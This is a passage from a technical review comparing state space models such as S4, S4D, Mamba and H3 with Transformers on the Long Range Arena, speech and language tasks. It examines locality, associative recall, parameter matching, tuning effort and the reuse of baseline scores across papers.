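Hajra (2025), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, offers a possible reason why ordinary attention needs such help. If every step must attend to its own set of neighbours, the pattern of weights becomes more complex as the sequence grows, while the vectors that produce the attention scores stay the same size. In a synthetic task, the scores needed to reproduce the pattern grew rapidly with length but stayed small when attention was limited to a local window.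 Hajra's other experiments concern the training stability of language models, so the connection to LRA scores is only plausible.

The same bias can hurt when the answer depends on one exact item. *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2024), a later version of their paper, tests LaS attention on Select, a synthetic task in which the model has to pick out an element of the sequence. LaS attention had an R² of 0.783, compared with 0.971 for ordinary attention. It is therefore worse at one of the simplest long-range operations, even though it scores almost 15 points higher than a well-tuned Transformer on the LRA.

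### sCIFAR and raw speech

Solozabal and colleagues came close to this experiment on sCIFAR when they tested S4D with shortened kernels. A full version would also test other model designs, and kernels too short to reach the next row of pixels. Their permuted photographs would make a good control, because accuracy on them would show how well a network can do with colours but no local shapes.

In a related experiment on sCIFAR and speech, Romero, Bruintjes and colleagues (2021), in *FlexConv*, compared a network whose kernels were as long as the input with one whose kernels started short and whose length was adjusted during training. Both networks had slightly more than 100,000 parameters and generated their kernels in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent.

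| Task | Full-length kernels | Learned length |
|---|---|---|
| sCIFAR | 74.58 | 78.99 |
| SC10, raw waveform | 80.69 | 88.03 |
| SC10, MFCC | 97.01 | 97.10 |
| Permuted MNIST | 98.57 | 98.61 |
| Noise-padded CIFAR-10 | 67.52 | 67.11 |

Starting with short kernels helped on flattened photographs (sCIFAR) and raw speech, where neighbouring steps are closely related. It made almost no difference on permuted digits and slightly hurt accuracy on the noise-padded photographs, where the useful input lies far back. Starting the kernels at the far end instead raised accuracy on that task to 68.33%. These results support locality as an explanation for scores on sCIFAR and raw speech, but they don't set an upper bound on the dependency range, because the kernels were free to grow.

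Nobody appears to have published the fixed-kernel experiment on raw speech. Copying the LRA version would be of little use, because six layers with kernels of width 61 cover only 361 samples. That is 23 milliseconds, or about two cycles of a low voice, which is too short for recognizing individual speech sounds. *Estimating Phoneme Class Conditional Probabilities from Raw Speech Signal* (2013) tried windows of 100 to 700 milliseconds and got the best results with 270 milliseconds, or 4,320 samples. Six layers would need kernels of width 721 to cover that much.

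A practical test would shorten the sequence first. *Very Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Raw Waveforms* (2016) does this by a factor of 16 in the first two layers and averages over time at the end. Its first kernel covers 10 milliseconds and should stay fixed, because much shorter or longer ones did poorly. At 16,000 samples per second, each remaining step would then represent one millisecond. Six more layers with kernels of width 5 to 61 would give windows of 25 to 361 milliseconds, including the 270 milliseconds that worked best for speech sounds, and kernels of width 167 would cover the full second.

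The test should also hold the number of parameters constant, which the LRA experiment didn't do. *The Receptive Field as a Regularizer in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) does this in networks that classify acoustic scenes from spectrograms, by adding or removing pooling layers to change the receptive field. Dilation, which spaces the kernel weights further apart, would work too, since it also enlarges the receptive field, as *Receptive Field Regularization Techniques for Audio Classification and Tagging* (2021) explains. If accuracy on SC35 levelled off at a window of, say, 100 milliseconds, retraining S4 with kernels cut to match would show whether S4 itself gains anything from the rest of the word.

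## Benchmark scores and language modelling

S4's results on text look nothing like its results on the LRA. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues took a strong Transformer language model, replaced its attention layers with S4 layers and trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The usual score for such a model is perplexity. It depends on the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and lower is better:

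perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

The S4 version had a perplexity of 20.95 and the Transformer 20.51, with about 250 million parameters each. This means S4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 4.8% and the Transformer 4.9%. S4 was slightly worse than the Transformer at modelling text, although it scored 32 points higher on the LRA. It was still well ahead of earlier models without attention, the best of which had a perplexity of 23.3, and it generated text 60 times as fast as the Transformer.

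The kind of data seems to matter more than the format of the task. Language modelling and pixel prediction both involve predicting the next item from the earlier ones, but S4 clearly beat an ordinary Transformer on pixels and did not beat it on words. S4 needed 2.85 bits per colour value to predict flattened photographs, compared with 3.47 for the Transformer.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) found a larger gap on text in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They trained models with about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and S4D had a perplexity of 24.9 compared with 20.6 for the Transformer. To find the cause, they used artificial tasks with only 20 or 30 steps.

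### Looking up an earlier pair

One of these tasks tests associative recall, the ability to look up an earlier pair by its key. The model reads a row of letters and digits such as

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

and must answer 2, because 2 followed the first "a". The answer is seven steps before the final letter. If the row ended in "b" instead, the answer would be 3, only three steps back. A convolution kernel with fixed weights treats the input seven steps back the same way in both cases, so a single SSM layer can't choose the distance according to the letter. Several layers with nonlinear functions between them can do this only imperfectly.

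In the other task, induction, the model must output the symbol that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer models on both tasks and the perplexity of larger models on OpenWebText. Gated State Spaces is an SSM designed for language.

| Model | Induction, 30 symbols (chance 5) | Recall, 20 symbols (chance 25) | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
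| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

S4D is closely related to the model that learned Path-X over 16,384 steps, but it got one in seven answers wrong on a recall task with sequences of only 20 symbols. Input length therefore can't explain its difficulty with recall.

H3 is the SSM that Fu and colleagues built to fix this. It computes three signals, q, k and v, from the input and combines them by multiplication:

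output = q × SSM₂(SSM₁(k) × v)

SSM₁ stores the last few symbols, and SSM₂ can hold a value for the rest of the sequence. Suppose one part of the layer handles the key "a". When the model processes the 2, SSM₁'s output shows that the previous symbol was "a", so the first multiplication passes the 2 to SSM₂. The same multiplication blocks the other digits because they follow different letters. At the final "a", the second multiplication outputs the stored 2.

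This change removed about nine tenths of S4D's perplexity gap to the Transformer. A version of H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer's. However, results on the artificial tasks don't reliably predict results on language, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but better on text.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, looked for the same weakness in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models and separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. For example, if "Hakuna Matata" appears in a passage, a model that later reads "Hakuna" can look up what followed it the first time. They counted a token as recall if it completed a pair that had already appeared in the passage but was rare in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention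 and the other models.

The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters. Hyena and RWKV, like H3, combine long-range mixing with multiplication, while the long convolution has no such multiplication.

| Model | All tokens | Recall cases | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
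| Long convolution | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

In recall cases, attention typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%, Hyena 26% and the long convolution less than 8%. Similar long convolutions had averaged 86% on the LRA. An attention model with 70 million parameters still handled recall cases better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

This gap was unexpected because Hyena and H3 had already solved artificial recall tasks. Arora and colleagues explain that those tasks had one question per sequence, at a fixed position, and few distinct symbols. Real text can require several lookups at different distances, with a vocabulary larger than the number of features per step. They prove that, unlike attention, a model built from fixed convolutions and multiplications needs more features as the sequence gets longer. Adding sparse attention whose pattern depends on the input closed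 97.4% of the gap.

The LRA has no task comparable to recall. Its Retrieval task, despite the name, depends mostly on short-range patterns. In pixel and speech classification, the question is the same for every input, so the model can learn during training what to keep. In recall, the input doesn't show which pair is needed until the key appears again.

### Mamba's strengths and weaknesses

Mamba has nearly the opposite profile. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the step size Δ and the matrices B and C depend on the current input, which they call selection. In the simplest case, with one number as the state, the update becomes

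hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where the gate gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input xₜ. With gₜ near 0, the model ignores the input and keeps its memory. With gₜ near 1, it discards its memory and stores the input. Because the weights now change from step to step, the layer can no longer run as one long convolution, so Gu and Dao wrote a fast parallel algorithm for the recurrence.

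*Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces* tested selection on a version of the copying task in which the symbols to remember lie at random positions among the blanks. S4 scored 18.3%, and the same network with a selective layer scored 97.0%. On an induction task, Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 steps and gave perfect answers on sequences of more than a million. On real text, in models of about 350 million parameters, replacing the S4 layer with a selective one lowered perplexity from 10.56 to 8.69.

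Mamba's published average on the LRA, however, is 66.6%, about 20 points below S4's. The origin of this figure is unclear, because *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* credits it to the Mamba paper, which has no LRA experiments. *Naju* reports a similarly low average from a separate comparison. But *MS-SSM* lists Mamba at 90.1% on sCIFAR, while its LRA score on nearly the same photographs in greyscale is 69.8%. S4 loses only 2.5 points between the two tasks, so some of Mamba's deficit probably comes from the training set-up.

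### Three explanations and a larger effect

In their block-biased Mamba paper, Yu and Erichson give three reasons for Mamba's low LRA scores. The first is that its features share B and C, whereas each feature in S4D has its own, so adding features gives Mamba less new capacity. They prove that a single S4D layer can approximate any continuous function of its input sequence if it is wide enough, while a single selective layer with a fixed Δ can't, however wide it is. When they made S4D's features share B and C too, its accuracy on LRA Image fell from about 88% to below 80%.

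Their second explanation is that selection can erase memory too readily. In a component with A = −1, the share of the state that survives a step is

exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + eᶻ)

where z is a weighted sum of the current input's features plus a constant. At z = −7, the state keeps 99.9% of its value, but a single step with z = 5 leaves less than 1%. This is useful when a word marks a change of topic, but there is little reason for a pixel of a certain colour to wipe out the rest of a photograph. Yu and Erichson tested this with a task in which the model had to report the size of the first input after reading a noisy last one. The selective model failed when the first input was small and the noise large, while S4D coped. Practical versions of Mamba rescale their inputs, which reduces the problem.

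The third reason is unstable training. On the LRA, Yu and Erichson saw single weight updates reduce an accurate selective model to random guessing. For a simplified model with one feature, they prove that the gradient for Δ can grow faster with sequence length than S4D's, by a factor of at least the square root of the length. Going from LRA Image to Path-X would make this factor about four times larger.

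Yu and Erichson's new design, B₂S₆, splits the features into blocks that each make their own selection. It also adds a term to B that differs between features and doesn't depend on the input, and it trains the weights behind Δ more slowly. With these changes and complex numbers, it averages 87.7% on the LRA, and its accuracy on Path-X is 97.9%, compared with 67.3% for Mamba. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, on flattened CIFAR-10 photographs when they removed parts of the design.

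| Version | 1 block | 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 81.6 | 87.2 |
| Without the added term in B | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| Real numbers instead of complex | 47.8 | 53.8 |

The largest loss, more than 33 points, comes from removing complex numbers, which is not among the three explanations. Without them, the state can't oscillate as S4D's does. Complex numbers are crucial for photographs, but Gu and Dao found them slightly harmful on text, with a perplexity of 9.16 for a standard complex initialization and 8.71 for a real one.

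B₂S₆ gained 21 points on the LRA with no clear change in language modelling. Yu and Erichson report that it performs about as well as Mamba in a preliminary test on SlimPajama, another text collection.

### Mamba on raw audio and DNA

Gu and Dao tested selective layers on raw sound, using four hours of solo piano recordings at 16,000 samples per second. The models had about 6 million parameters and predicted the next sample in sequences of 2,048 to 262,144 steps. Using selective layers instead of S4 layers throughout made the predictions significantly worse. They suggest that a layer that treats every step alike suits sound well because sound is smooth and evenly sampled.

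They then kept S4 layers near the raw samples and changed only the inner layers, which receive a shortened sequence. Most of the difference disappeared. In the main piano experiment, two stages each shortened the sequence by a factor of 16, so each inner step covered 256 samples, or 16 milliseconds of sound. Selection did little harm at that scale, which is close to the length of an MFCC frame.

The results on speech are more favourable to Mamba. Gu and Dao trained models to generate the ten spoken digits from Speech Commands, sample by sample. A Mamba model with 6.1 million parameters had a Fréchet inception distance of 0.94, compared with 1.99 for SaShiMi, an S4-based model with 5.8 million. This measure compares the statistics of generated and real clips, and lower is better. Using Mamba blocks in the layers nearest the waveform also helped, although this changed the whole block, not only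 the selection mechanism. Mamba is therefore not weak on raw audio in general, but the piano experiment isolates the effect of selection better.

Mamba also did well on a classification task with very long inputs. After pretraining on human DNA, it had to identify which of five great apes a stretch of DNA came from, where random guessing is right 20% of the time. A model with 7 million parameters scored 30.0% on stretches of 1,024 letters and 81.3% on about a million. Longer stretches contain more clues, so the higher score doesn't prove that the model combined distant ones, but it had to retain what it found until the last step.

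### How much context the next word needs

Perplexity is not a good measure of long-range ability either. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a language model needs to predict the next token. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 7,000 tokens, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For each prediction, they showed the model only the last 32 tokens, then gradually added earlier ones until it ranked the correct token first, with a probability at least 20 percentage points above the runner-up.

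In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough to predict the next token. Average perplexity therefore mostly reflects how well a model uses the previous few sentences. A model without access to any earlier text could still predict most tokens correctly.

The figure probably overstates how local language is, because Vakilian and colleagues included only predictions that the model already got right with confidence, which leaves out many hard ones. They also used a stricter measure: how much context is needed to nearly reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Short contexts were still enough for most predictions under a loose threshold, but under a tight one many predictions needed much more of the text, sometimes nearly all of it.

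If most tokens depend on recent text, S4's near-tie in perplexity on WikiText-103 is weak evidence of how either model uses distant text. The gap that Arora and colleagues found can also arise over short distances. In their "Hakuna Matata" example, the model has to look back only about ten tokens.

### Tests for long documents

Developers of long-context language models therefore test them directly on long documents. In Needle in a Haystack, a common early test, the model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long text. RULER, a later set of artificial tasks, adds harder searches and chains of linked facts. These tests are closer to associative recall than to the LRA, because the question determines which part of the text matters.

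He, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *LooGLE v2* that finding one fact is too easy. Their benchmark has 1,934 questions about texts of 16,000 to 2 million tokens, from law, finance, games and software. In one task, the model must fill in the missing citations in a court ruling from a list that includes similar laws. In another, it must calculate a financial ratio to within 5% from numbers spread through an annual report. In a third, it must trace how one function in a program calls another through several files.

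The best of the ten main models scored 59.2%. The models, which included GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher. He et al. cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's context window, so a wrong answer from a model with a short window could mean that the evidence had been removed, not that the model failed to use it.

This test differs from the pixel and waveform tasks in nearly every way. Its models have already trained on huge text collections and answer many kinds of questions, while an sCIFAR model learns one fixed task from 50,000 labelled photographs. None of the six models that He and colleagues ran locally for the main comparison is an SSM, so the results can't show whether a lead on the LRA carries over to long documents.

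### Signals and symbols

Gu and Dao place data on a spectrum from continuous signals, such as sound, to discrete symbols, such as text and DNA. SSMs began as equations for continuous signals, and Gu and Dao think selection improves their performance on symbols but worsens it somewhat on signals. If they are right, high scores on flattened photographs and waveforms mainly measure how well a design suits signal processing and are weak evidence of how well it models language. The piano experiment, the opposite effects of complex numbers and the results for B₂S₆ are all consistent with this view.

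The LRA results as a whole fit the prediction less well. Mamba should do well on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, which all use symbols, but its published scores on ListOps and Retrieval are about 20 points below S4's. The selective model S7 fits better, since it beats S4 on all three tasks and falls far behind only on the image tasks. Mamba's low scores on the symbol tasks may be due more to training or design details than to selection.

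These benchmarks remain relevant to people who work with signals, despite their weak connection to language. A heart monitor or a keyword detector receives evenly spaced measurements and makes the same kind of prediction every time, often with a small model and limited labelled data. SC35 and the BIDMC vital signs tasks resemble that work much more closely than a test on legal documents does.

Even for this purpose, the benchmarks don't test models on a continuous stream. Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, point out that many sequence models simplify learning by assuming short inputs or complete sequences supplied in advance. A monitor receives a stream with no fixed end and has to respond as data arrives, so it can't use a bidirectional model that needs the whole recording. S4's causal score on SC35 is therefore more relevant to a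 monitor than its higher bidirectional score.

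## Matching models by size, compute and tuning

Heart monitors and keyword detectors need models that are small and fast enough to run on them, but the models behind the benchmark scores differ greatly in size and speed. The usual remedy is a parameter-matched comparison, in which all models have about the same number of trainable weights. This rules out the possibility that one model was more accurate only because it had more weights to fit the data.

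Models with the same number of weights can have a few wide layers or many narrow ones, and a large hidden state or a small one. They can also differ in arithmetic per step, memory used during training and how much effort went into finding good settings.

### One layer of each kind

Gu and colleagues' S4 model for raw speech on SC10 had H = 128 features and a state of N = 64 numbers per feature. In the basic version of S4 that Gu and colleagues describe, each feature has its own SSM with 5N trainable numbers, and a linear layer with H² weights then mixes the features. An attention layer has four matrices of H² weights each. Leaving out biases and other small terms, the counts are

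S4: 5NH + H² = 40,960 + 16,384 = 57,344  
Attention: 4H² = 65,536

The two layers have nearly the same number of parameters. That number doesn't depend on the sequence length L, because each layer reuses its weights at every step, but the amount of arithmetic does. Attention needs 4LH² multiplications for its matrices and 2L²H to compare all pairs of steps and average their values. S4 needs LH² to mix features, plus three fast Fourier transforms per feature. The table gives rough totals for one recording.

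| Layer | 161 MFCC steps | 16,000 raw samples |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 million multiplications | 67 billion |
| S4 | 6 million | 0.6 billion |
| Ratio | About 3 | About 100 |

These estimates leave out the cost of computing S4's kernels, which a whole batch of recordings shares.

The models also differ in memory use. For one recording, a single attention head produces 256 million weights between pairs of steps, which take up about 1 gigabyte. The Transformer in the MFCC experiments had eight heads and at least two layers, so storing these weights for training would take at least 16 gigabytes per recording. This fits Gu and colleagues' report that memory use made it impossible to train the Transformer on raw speech.

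The parameter count can also change while the arithmetic stays almost the same. In the S4D paper's small models, Gu and colleagues let all the features share A and B, because this generally had little effect on performance. If the features share everything except C, the S4 layer above shrinks from about 57,000 parameters to 25,000. A designer could then widen it from 128 features to 209 and still match the original's parameter count.

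Matching parameter counts can also change a model's depth. In the WikiText-103 experiment, the layers had 1,024 features. At that width, the mixing weights make up most of the parameters, and an S4 layer has only about a quarter as many parameters as an attention layer. To make up the difference, Gu and colleagues enlarged the mixing step and put two S4 layers in each of the 16 blocks. This brought the totals to 249 million and 247 million, but it gave S4 twice as many layers that move information along the sequence.

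### Choosing what to hold equal

Since these quantities can't all be equal at once, the right match depends on the question.

| Question | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| Does one change to a layer help? | Everything except that change |
| Which design does most with a limited number of weights? | Parameters and tuning effort |
| Which design learns most on a fixed training budget? | Training time or arithmetic |
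| How well can each design do at its best? | Tuning effort, with the size of each model free |
| Which model should go on this device? | The device's limits on delay, memory and power |

Earlier experiments show how much the choice of what to match matters. Romero and colleagues compared models on raw speech using equal computing time, which is useful to someone with one processor and limited time, but not to someone who can wait for the slower models. Amos and colleagues fixed the number of training passes to answer the narrower question of whether extra training explained the benefit of pretraining.

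The result can also depend on how long the models are trained. The S4D paper compares S4 with a version of S4D whose starting values come from S4's matrix. After one pass through the SC35 recordings, S4 had a validation accuracy of 62.2% and this S4D version 47.5%, a gap of 14.7 percentage points. Their best accuracies were 90.7% and 88.5%, a gap of only 2.2 points.

### The size rule of the Long Range Arena

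Tay and colleagues allow researchers to copy the published Long Range Arena table into a new paper only if the model size stays the same, the new model has no pretraining, and the basic task set-up doesn't change. The instructions that accompany the code are more specific about size, allowing a new model at most 10% more parameters than the base Transformer and requiring the same embedding size, hidden dimensions and number of layers. Researchers who want other settings can use a "free-for-all" category, but Tay and colleagues then ask them to rerun the older models instead of quoting the leaderboard.

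Gu and colleagues quoted the original scores beside S4's, although S4 didn't meet these conditions. The table compares the original Transformer with the S4 configuration that produced the updated scores. The parameter counts are estimates from the published dimensions. For S4 they cover only the mixing weights, so the full S4 models are larger.

| Task | Transformer, layers × width | Weights in its layers | S4, layers × width | Mixing weights |
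|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 6 × 512 | 18.9 million | 8 × 128 | 0.26 million |
| Text | 6 × 512 | 18.9 million | 6 × 256 | 0.79 million |
| Retrieval | 4 × 128 | 0.79 million | 6 × 256 | 0.79 million |
| Image | 3 × 64 | 0.10 million | 6 × 512 | 3.1 million |
| Pathfinder | 4 × 128 | 0.39 million | 6 × 256 | 0.79 million |

On Image, S4 has more than 30 times as many parameters as the Transformer, where the rule would allow 1.1 times as many. On ListOps and Text, S4 is far smaller than the Transformer but about 23 points more accurate, so size can't explain its lead there. The first published version of S4 was even smaller on Text, with four layers of 64 features and roughly 100,000 parameters, and it beat the Transformer by almost 12 points.

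Size probably explains only part of the lead on Image as well. S4 scored 84.3% on sCIFAR, the colour version of the task, with at most 100,000 parameters. Even on Path-X, S4D versions with fewer than 200,000 parameters reached about 92%, the same as a full-size model with the same kind of starting values.

Changes to the set-up seem to have mattered more. Between the first S4 results and the updated ones, Gu and colleagues made the model bidirectional, added a gate to the mixing step, and adopted a new learning-rate schedule and regularization. They describe the SSM itself as unchanged, and they altered the depth or width only on ListOps and Text. S4's accuracy rose by about eight points on both Pathfinder and Path-X, and by 10.8 on Text, where the larger model may also have helped. The table still uses the Transformer's scores from 2020.

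The official leaderboard never became the usual place for these comparisons. It lists only two outside entries, neither of them an SSM, and the repository has been read-only since February 2025.

### How many settings each model got

Tuning effort is harder to match than size, and papers report it less often. The S4 paper gives more detail about its baselines than most. The table shows how many combinations of settings Gu and colleagues tried for each baseline on SC10.

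| Baseline | MFCC features | Raw waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8 | None, since it did not fit in memory |
| Performer | 8 | 1 |
| ExpRNN | 6 | 4, with far smaller hidden states |
| LipschitzRNN | 6 | None, since it was too slow |

A hyperparameter search raises the score even if the model doesn't change. If the accuracies of different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three points, the best of eight settings will score on average 4.3 points higher than a single setting picked at random. In practice the gain could be larger, because some settings fail completely.

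Performer was run on raw speech in only one configuration, with four attention heads instead of eight, no dropout and one learning rate. ExpRNN had 32 or 64 hidden units on raw speech, compared with 256 or 512 on MFCCs. It would be surprising if eight more tries had lifted Performer from 31% to S4's 98%, but its score is weak evidence about how well approximate attention can do on waveforms. The paper lists S4's best settings on each task but not how many were tried.

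The modified WaveGAN discriminator, by contrast, is much larger than S4, with 26.3 million parameters to S4's 0.3 million, so S4 did not outperform it by being larger. The comparison is good evidence that S4 uses its parameters efficiently. It doesn't show how well a convolutional network of S4's size would perform, because Gu and colleagues didn't shrink the discriminator.

One alternative to separate searches is to give every model the same training recipe. Khushiyant and Thakkar (2026), in *HELIX*, compared a bidirectional Mamba model, an attention model and a hybrid with one attention layer among five Mamba layers. They matched the sizes layer by layer. After counting the parameters in a Mamba layer, they solved for the width of the feed-forward network that gives an attention layer the same total:

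feed-forward width = (P_Mamba − P_attention − P_norm) / (2d + 1)

Here d is the number of features, 256, and the P terms are the parameter counts of the Mamba layer, the attention matrices and the normalization steps. All three models had about 8.3 million parameters.

On one-second Speech Commands recordings, cut into 100 frames of raw samples, the hybrid scored 92.9%, Mamba 90.3% and attention 82.4%. Khushiyant and Thakkar argue that a ten-point gap between matched models must come from the architecture, but it could come partly from the learning rate, because a shared training recipe can suit one design better than another. They added gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates, because the SSMs occasionally diverged without it, and they don't report tuning attention separately. With spectrograms as input, the same attention design scored 91.3%, so its low score is specific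 to raw frames and not due to a general lack of capacity.

Even when the models were matched by size, not all of them could train on long recordings. The attention model ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte processor when given five-minute recordings of 30,000 frames. Mamba and the hybrid could train on them, and the hybrid beat Mamba by 11.5 points at identifying the speaker.

A third approach is to report how accuracy changes as the settings vary. Solozabal and colleagues did this for the upper limit on the step size in S4D and for the corresponding setting in their own version, S4D-DFouT. Their version's accuracy was less sensitive to this setting, especially on LRA Image and Pathfinder. This is useful even when the best scores are close, because a less sensitive model needs a smaller search over settings.

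### Two controlled experiments on SSMs

The cleanest comparisons change one part of a model and keep the rest fixed. Gu and colleagues did this for S4 on sCIFAR, with a limit of 100,000 parameters, a simple learning-rate schedule and no regularization. Validation accuracies differed by more than 15 points, although every trainable model fitted the training images. Since the models had the same size limit, capacity is unlikely to explain the gap.

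They then separated the effect of S4's special structure, which makes A fast to compute with, from the effect of the HiPPO values that fill A at the start. Random values in the same structure still did poorly, so the benefit came mainly from the HiPPO values. Adding a little dropout didn't change the pattern. With dropout, the full S4 method reached the 84.3% mentioned above, about seven points below the 7.9-million-parameter model. That model had almost 80 times as many parameters and a different training set-up, but its lead was less than half the spread between starting matrices.

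The S4D paper extends this approach to three datasets: sCIFAR, SC35 with causal models, and blood oxygen from the BIDMC recordings. Every model had four layers of 128 features and about 100,000 parameters, and was trained with a learning rate of 0.004. Gu and colleagues averaged the results over two or three random seeds.

Most design choices made little difference. The experiment tested two ways of computing the kernel, two ways of converting the continuous equation into steps, three ways of constraining how the state fades, and both a fixed and a trained B. Within each set of tests, accuracy varied by at most 0.6 points on photographs and 1.1 on speech. The blood-oxygen errors varied relatively more, from 0.110 to 0.136. The experiment used few seeds, and standard deviations reached 0.7 points on photographs and 0.6 on speech, so it can't reliably rank options half a point apart.

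The starting frequencies of the waves in the kernel mattered far more. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Gu and colleagues altered them.

| Version | Change to the starting values | sCIFAR | SC35, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | Random frequencies | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| S4D-Lin | All frequencies 100 times lower | −7.3 | −1.9 |
| S4D-Lin | All frequencies 100 times higher | −7.9 | −4.0 |
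| S4D-Inv | All frequencies 100 times lower | −5.0 | −0.1 |
| S4D-Inv | All frequencies 100 times higher | −7.8 | −52.3 |
| S4D-Inv | 2n + 1 replaced by n + 1 in the formula | −2.6 | −39.8 |

The last row looks like a trivial change. In S4D-Inv, the frequency of component n is

ωₙ = (N/π) (N/(2n + 1) − 1)

and n runs from 0 to N/2 − 1. With N = 64, the lowest frequency is about 0.3. Replacing 2n + 1 with n + 1 leaves the highest frequency unchanged but raises the lowest to about 20. With a step size of 0.001, the slowest wave then repeats every 308 samples instead of every 19,400. Multiplying all the frequencies by 100 also removes the slow waves. S4D-Lin has one component that doesn't oscillate at all, which multiplication leaves alone, and it lost only four points. The two collapses on speech may therefore have the same cause, a model that starts without any slow waves.

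Small effects can also add up. On Path-X, changing one choice at a time in models of 150,000 to 200,000 parameters usually moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But the combination of choices that defines DSS, an earlier diagonal SSM, scored 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for S4D.

The accuracy gap between two closely matched models can change with their size. In the small models, S4 had only about 500 more parameters than S4D, so size can't explain its lead over the S4D version that took its starting values from S4's matrix. That lead was 2.2 points on speech and 0.7 on photographs, compared with 0.03 on causal speech and 1.9 on photographs in the larger models. The small results are validation accuracies and the large ones are test accuracies, and the S4D score on photographs varied a lot between runs, but the speech lead clearly didn't carry over to the larger models.

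### Accuracy as a curve

Researchers can test a design at several sizes instead of picking one. Bittner, Schnöll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Efficient and interpretable raw audio classification with diagonal state space models* for S-Edge, a family of causal SSMs for raw Speech Commands recordings. The models have between 8,000 and 141,000 parameters, and most score between 90% and 95%. The largest scored 95.2%, while a causal S5 model with 208,000 parameters, about one and a half times as many, scored 95.8%.

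They also ran the models on an ARM Cortex-M4F, a small processor used in battery-powered devices. The largest model took 103 seconds to classify a one-second recording. The smallest scored 88.0% and took 0.29 seconds, which is fast enough to process live audio from a microphone.

Across the family, size varies by a factor of 17 and delay by a factor of 358. Delay probably varies more mainly because S-Edge lowers the time resolution between layers, so the later layers have fewer steps to process. This reduces the arithmetic without removing weights, so the parameter count doesn't reflect most of the difference in speed.

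Small keyword detectors that start from audio features can need far less compute than models that process raw waveforms. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) lists a convolutional network with 38.6 kilobytes of stored data that needs 5.4 million multiply-accumulate operations per recording. In a six-layer S4 model with 128 features, the mixing weights alone would need about 1.6 billion, because the model applies all 98,304 of them to each of 16,000 samples. The convolutional network comes from *Hello Edge* (2017), which looked for the most accurate architectures for microcontrollers instead of matching parameter counts.

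Accuracy is also worth plotting against state size. *Multirate State Space Models for End-to-End Processing of Pulse Density Modulated Speech* (2026) feeds SSMs the rapid stream of pulses that some digital microphones produce. Its best model reached 93.7% accuracy with a state of 128 numbers and a memory window of 8 milliseconds. With another type of state matrix, the best result was 93.4%, from a state of 512 numbers and a window of 32 milliseconds, so a matrix with 16 times as many entries brought no gain. A state of 32 numbers with a 2-millisecond window kept accuracy above 92% at the higher sampling rates.

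One training run can also produce a curve. *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference* trains a model with 32 spectral channels, randomly limiting how many it can use. The user can then choose one of ten budgets, from 2 channels to all 32. On SC10, three channels kept 99.55% of the full model's score, a loss of about 0.4 points. The full model was within 5% of its rivals' size, but that match alone would not have shown how little of its capacity the task needed.

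The safest way to choose a model for a device is to measure candidates on that device, since even operation counts depend on the counting method. *SpikCTU* (2026), which compares networks that communicate in pulses, counts some operations as multiplications followed by additions, and notes that some papers count every operation as a simple addition. This difference changes the energy ranking on one of its speech tasks. In the *STEdgeFormer* (2026) comparisons, some models didn't run at all because they needed operations that the neural accelerator chips don't support, and others had a few layers that fell back to the slower main processor.

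## Why scores from different papers cannot share a table

Rerunning a dozen older models takes a lot of compute, so many papers on new designs copy baseline scores from earlier tables. In *Efficient State Space Model via Fast Tensor Convolution and Block Diagonalization*, Liang and Li introduce an SSM called eSSM and reuse every baseline result as published, which they say is for a fair comparison. This can be reasonable, because a model's developers have the most reason to tune it well, and competitors who rerun it may get a lower score. But a copied score also depends on the training length, software, data split and averaging rule used to produce it, which the new table rarely reports.

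### A 22-point gap that disappears in a rerun

The LRA table in the S4 paper gives the original Transformer 57.46% on Retrieval and Nyströmformer 79.56%. Nyströmformer is a Transformer that approximates attention by comparing steps with a small set of averaged "landmarks". The two scores come from different code, which may explain why the approximation appears to beat the exact method by 22 points. The Transformer's score is from Tay and colleagues' original experiments, while Nyströmformer's is from *Nyströmformer* (2021), which rewrote the benchmark in another software framework.

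They had also rerun the ordinary Transformer, which scored 79.35%. *Luna* (2021), which is unrelated to the 2025 paper *LUNA*, reports a similar rerun.

| Source of the scores | Transformer, Retrieval (%) | Efficient model, Retrieval (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
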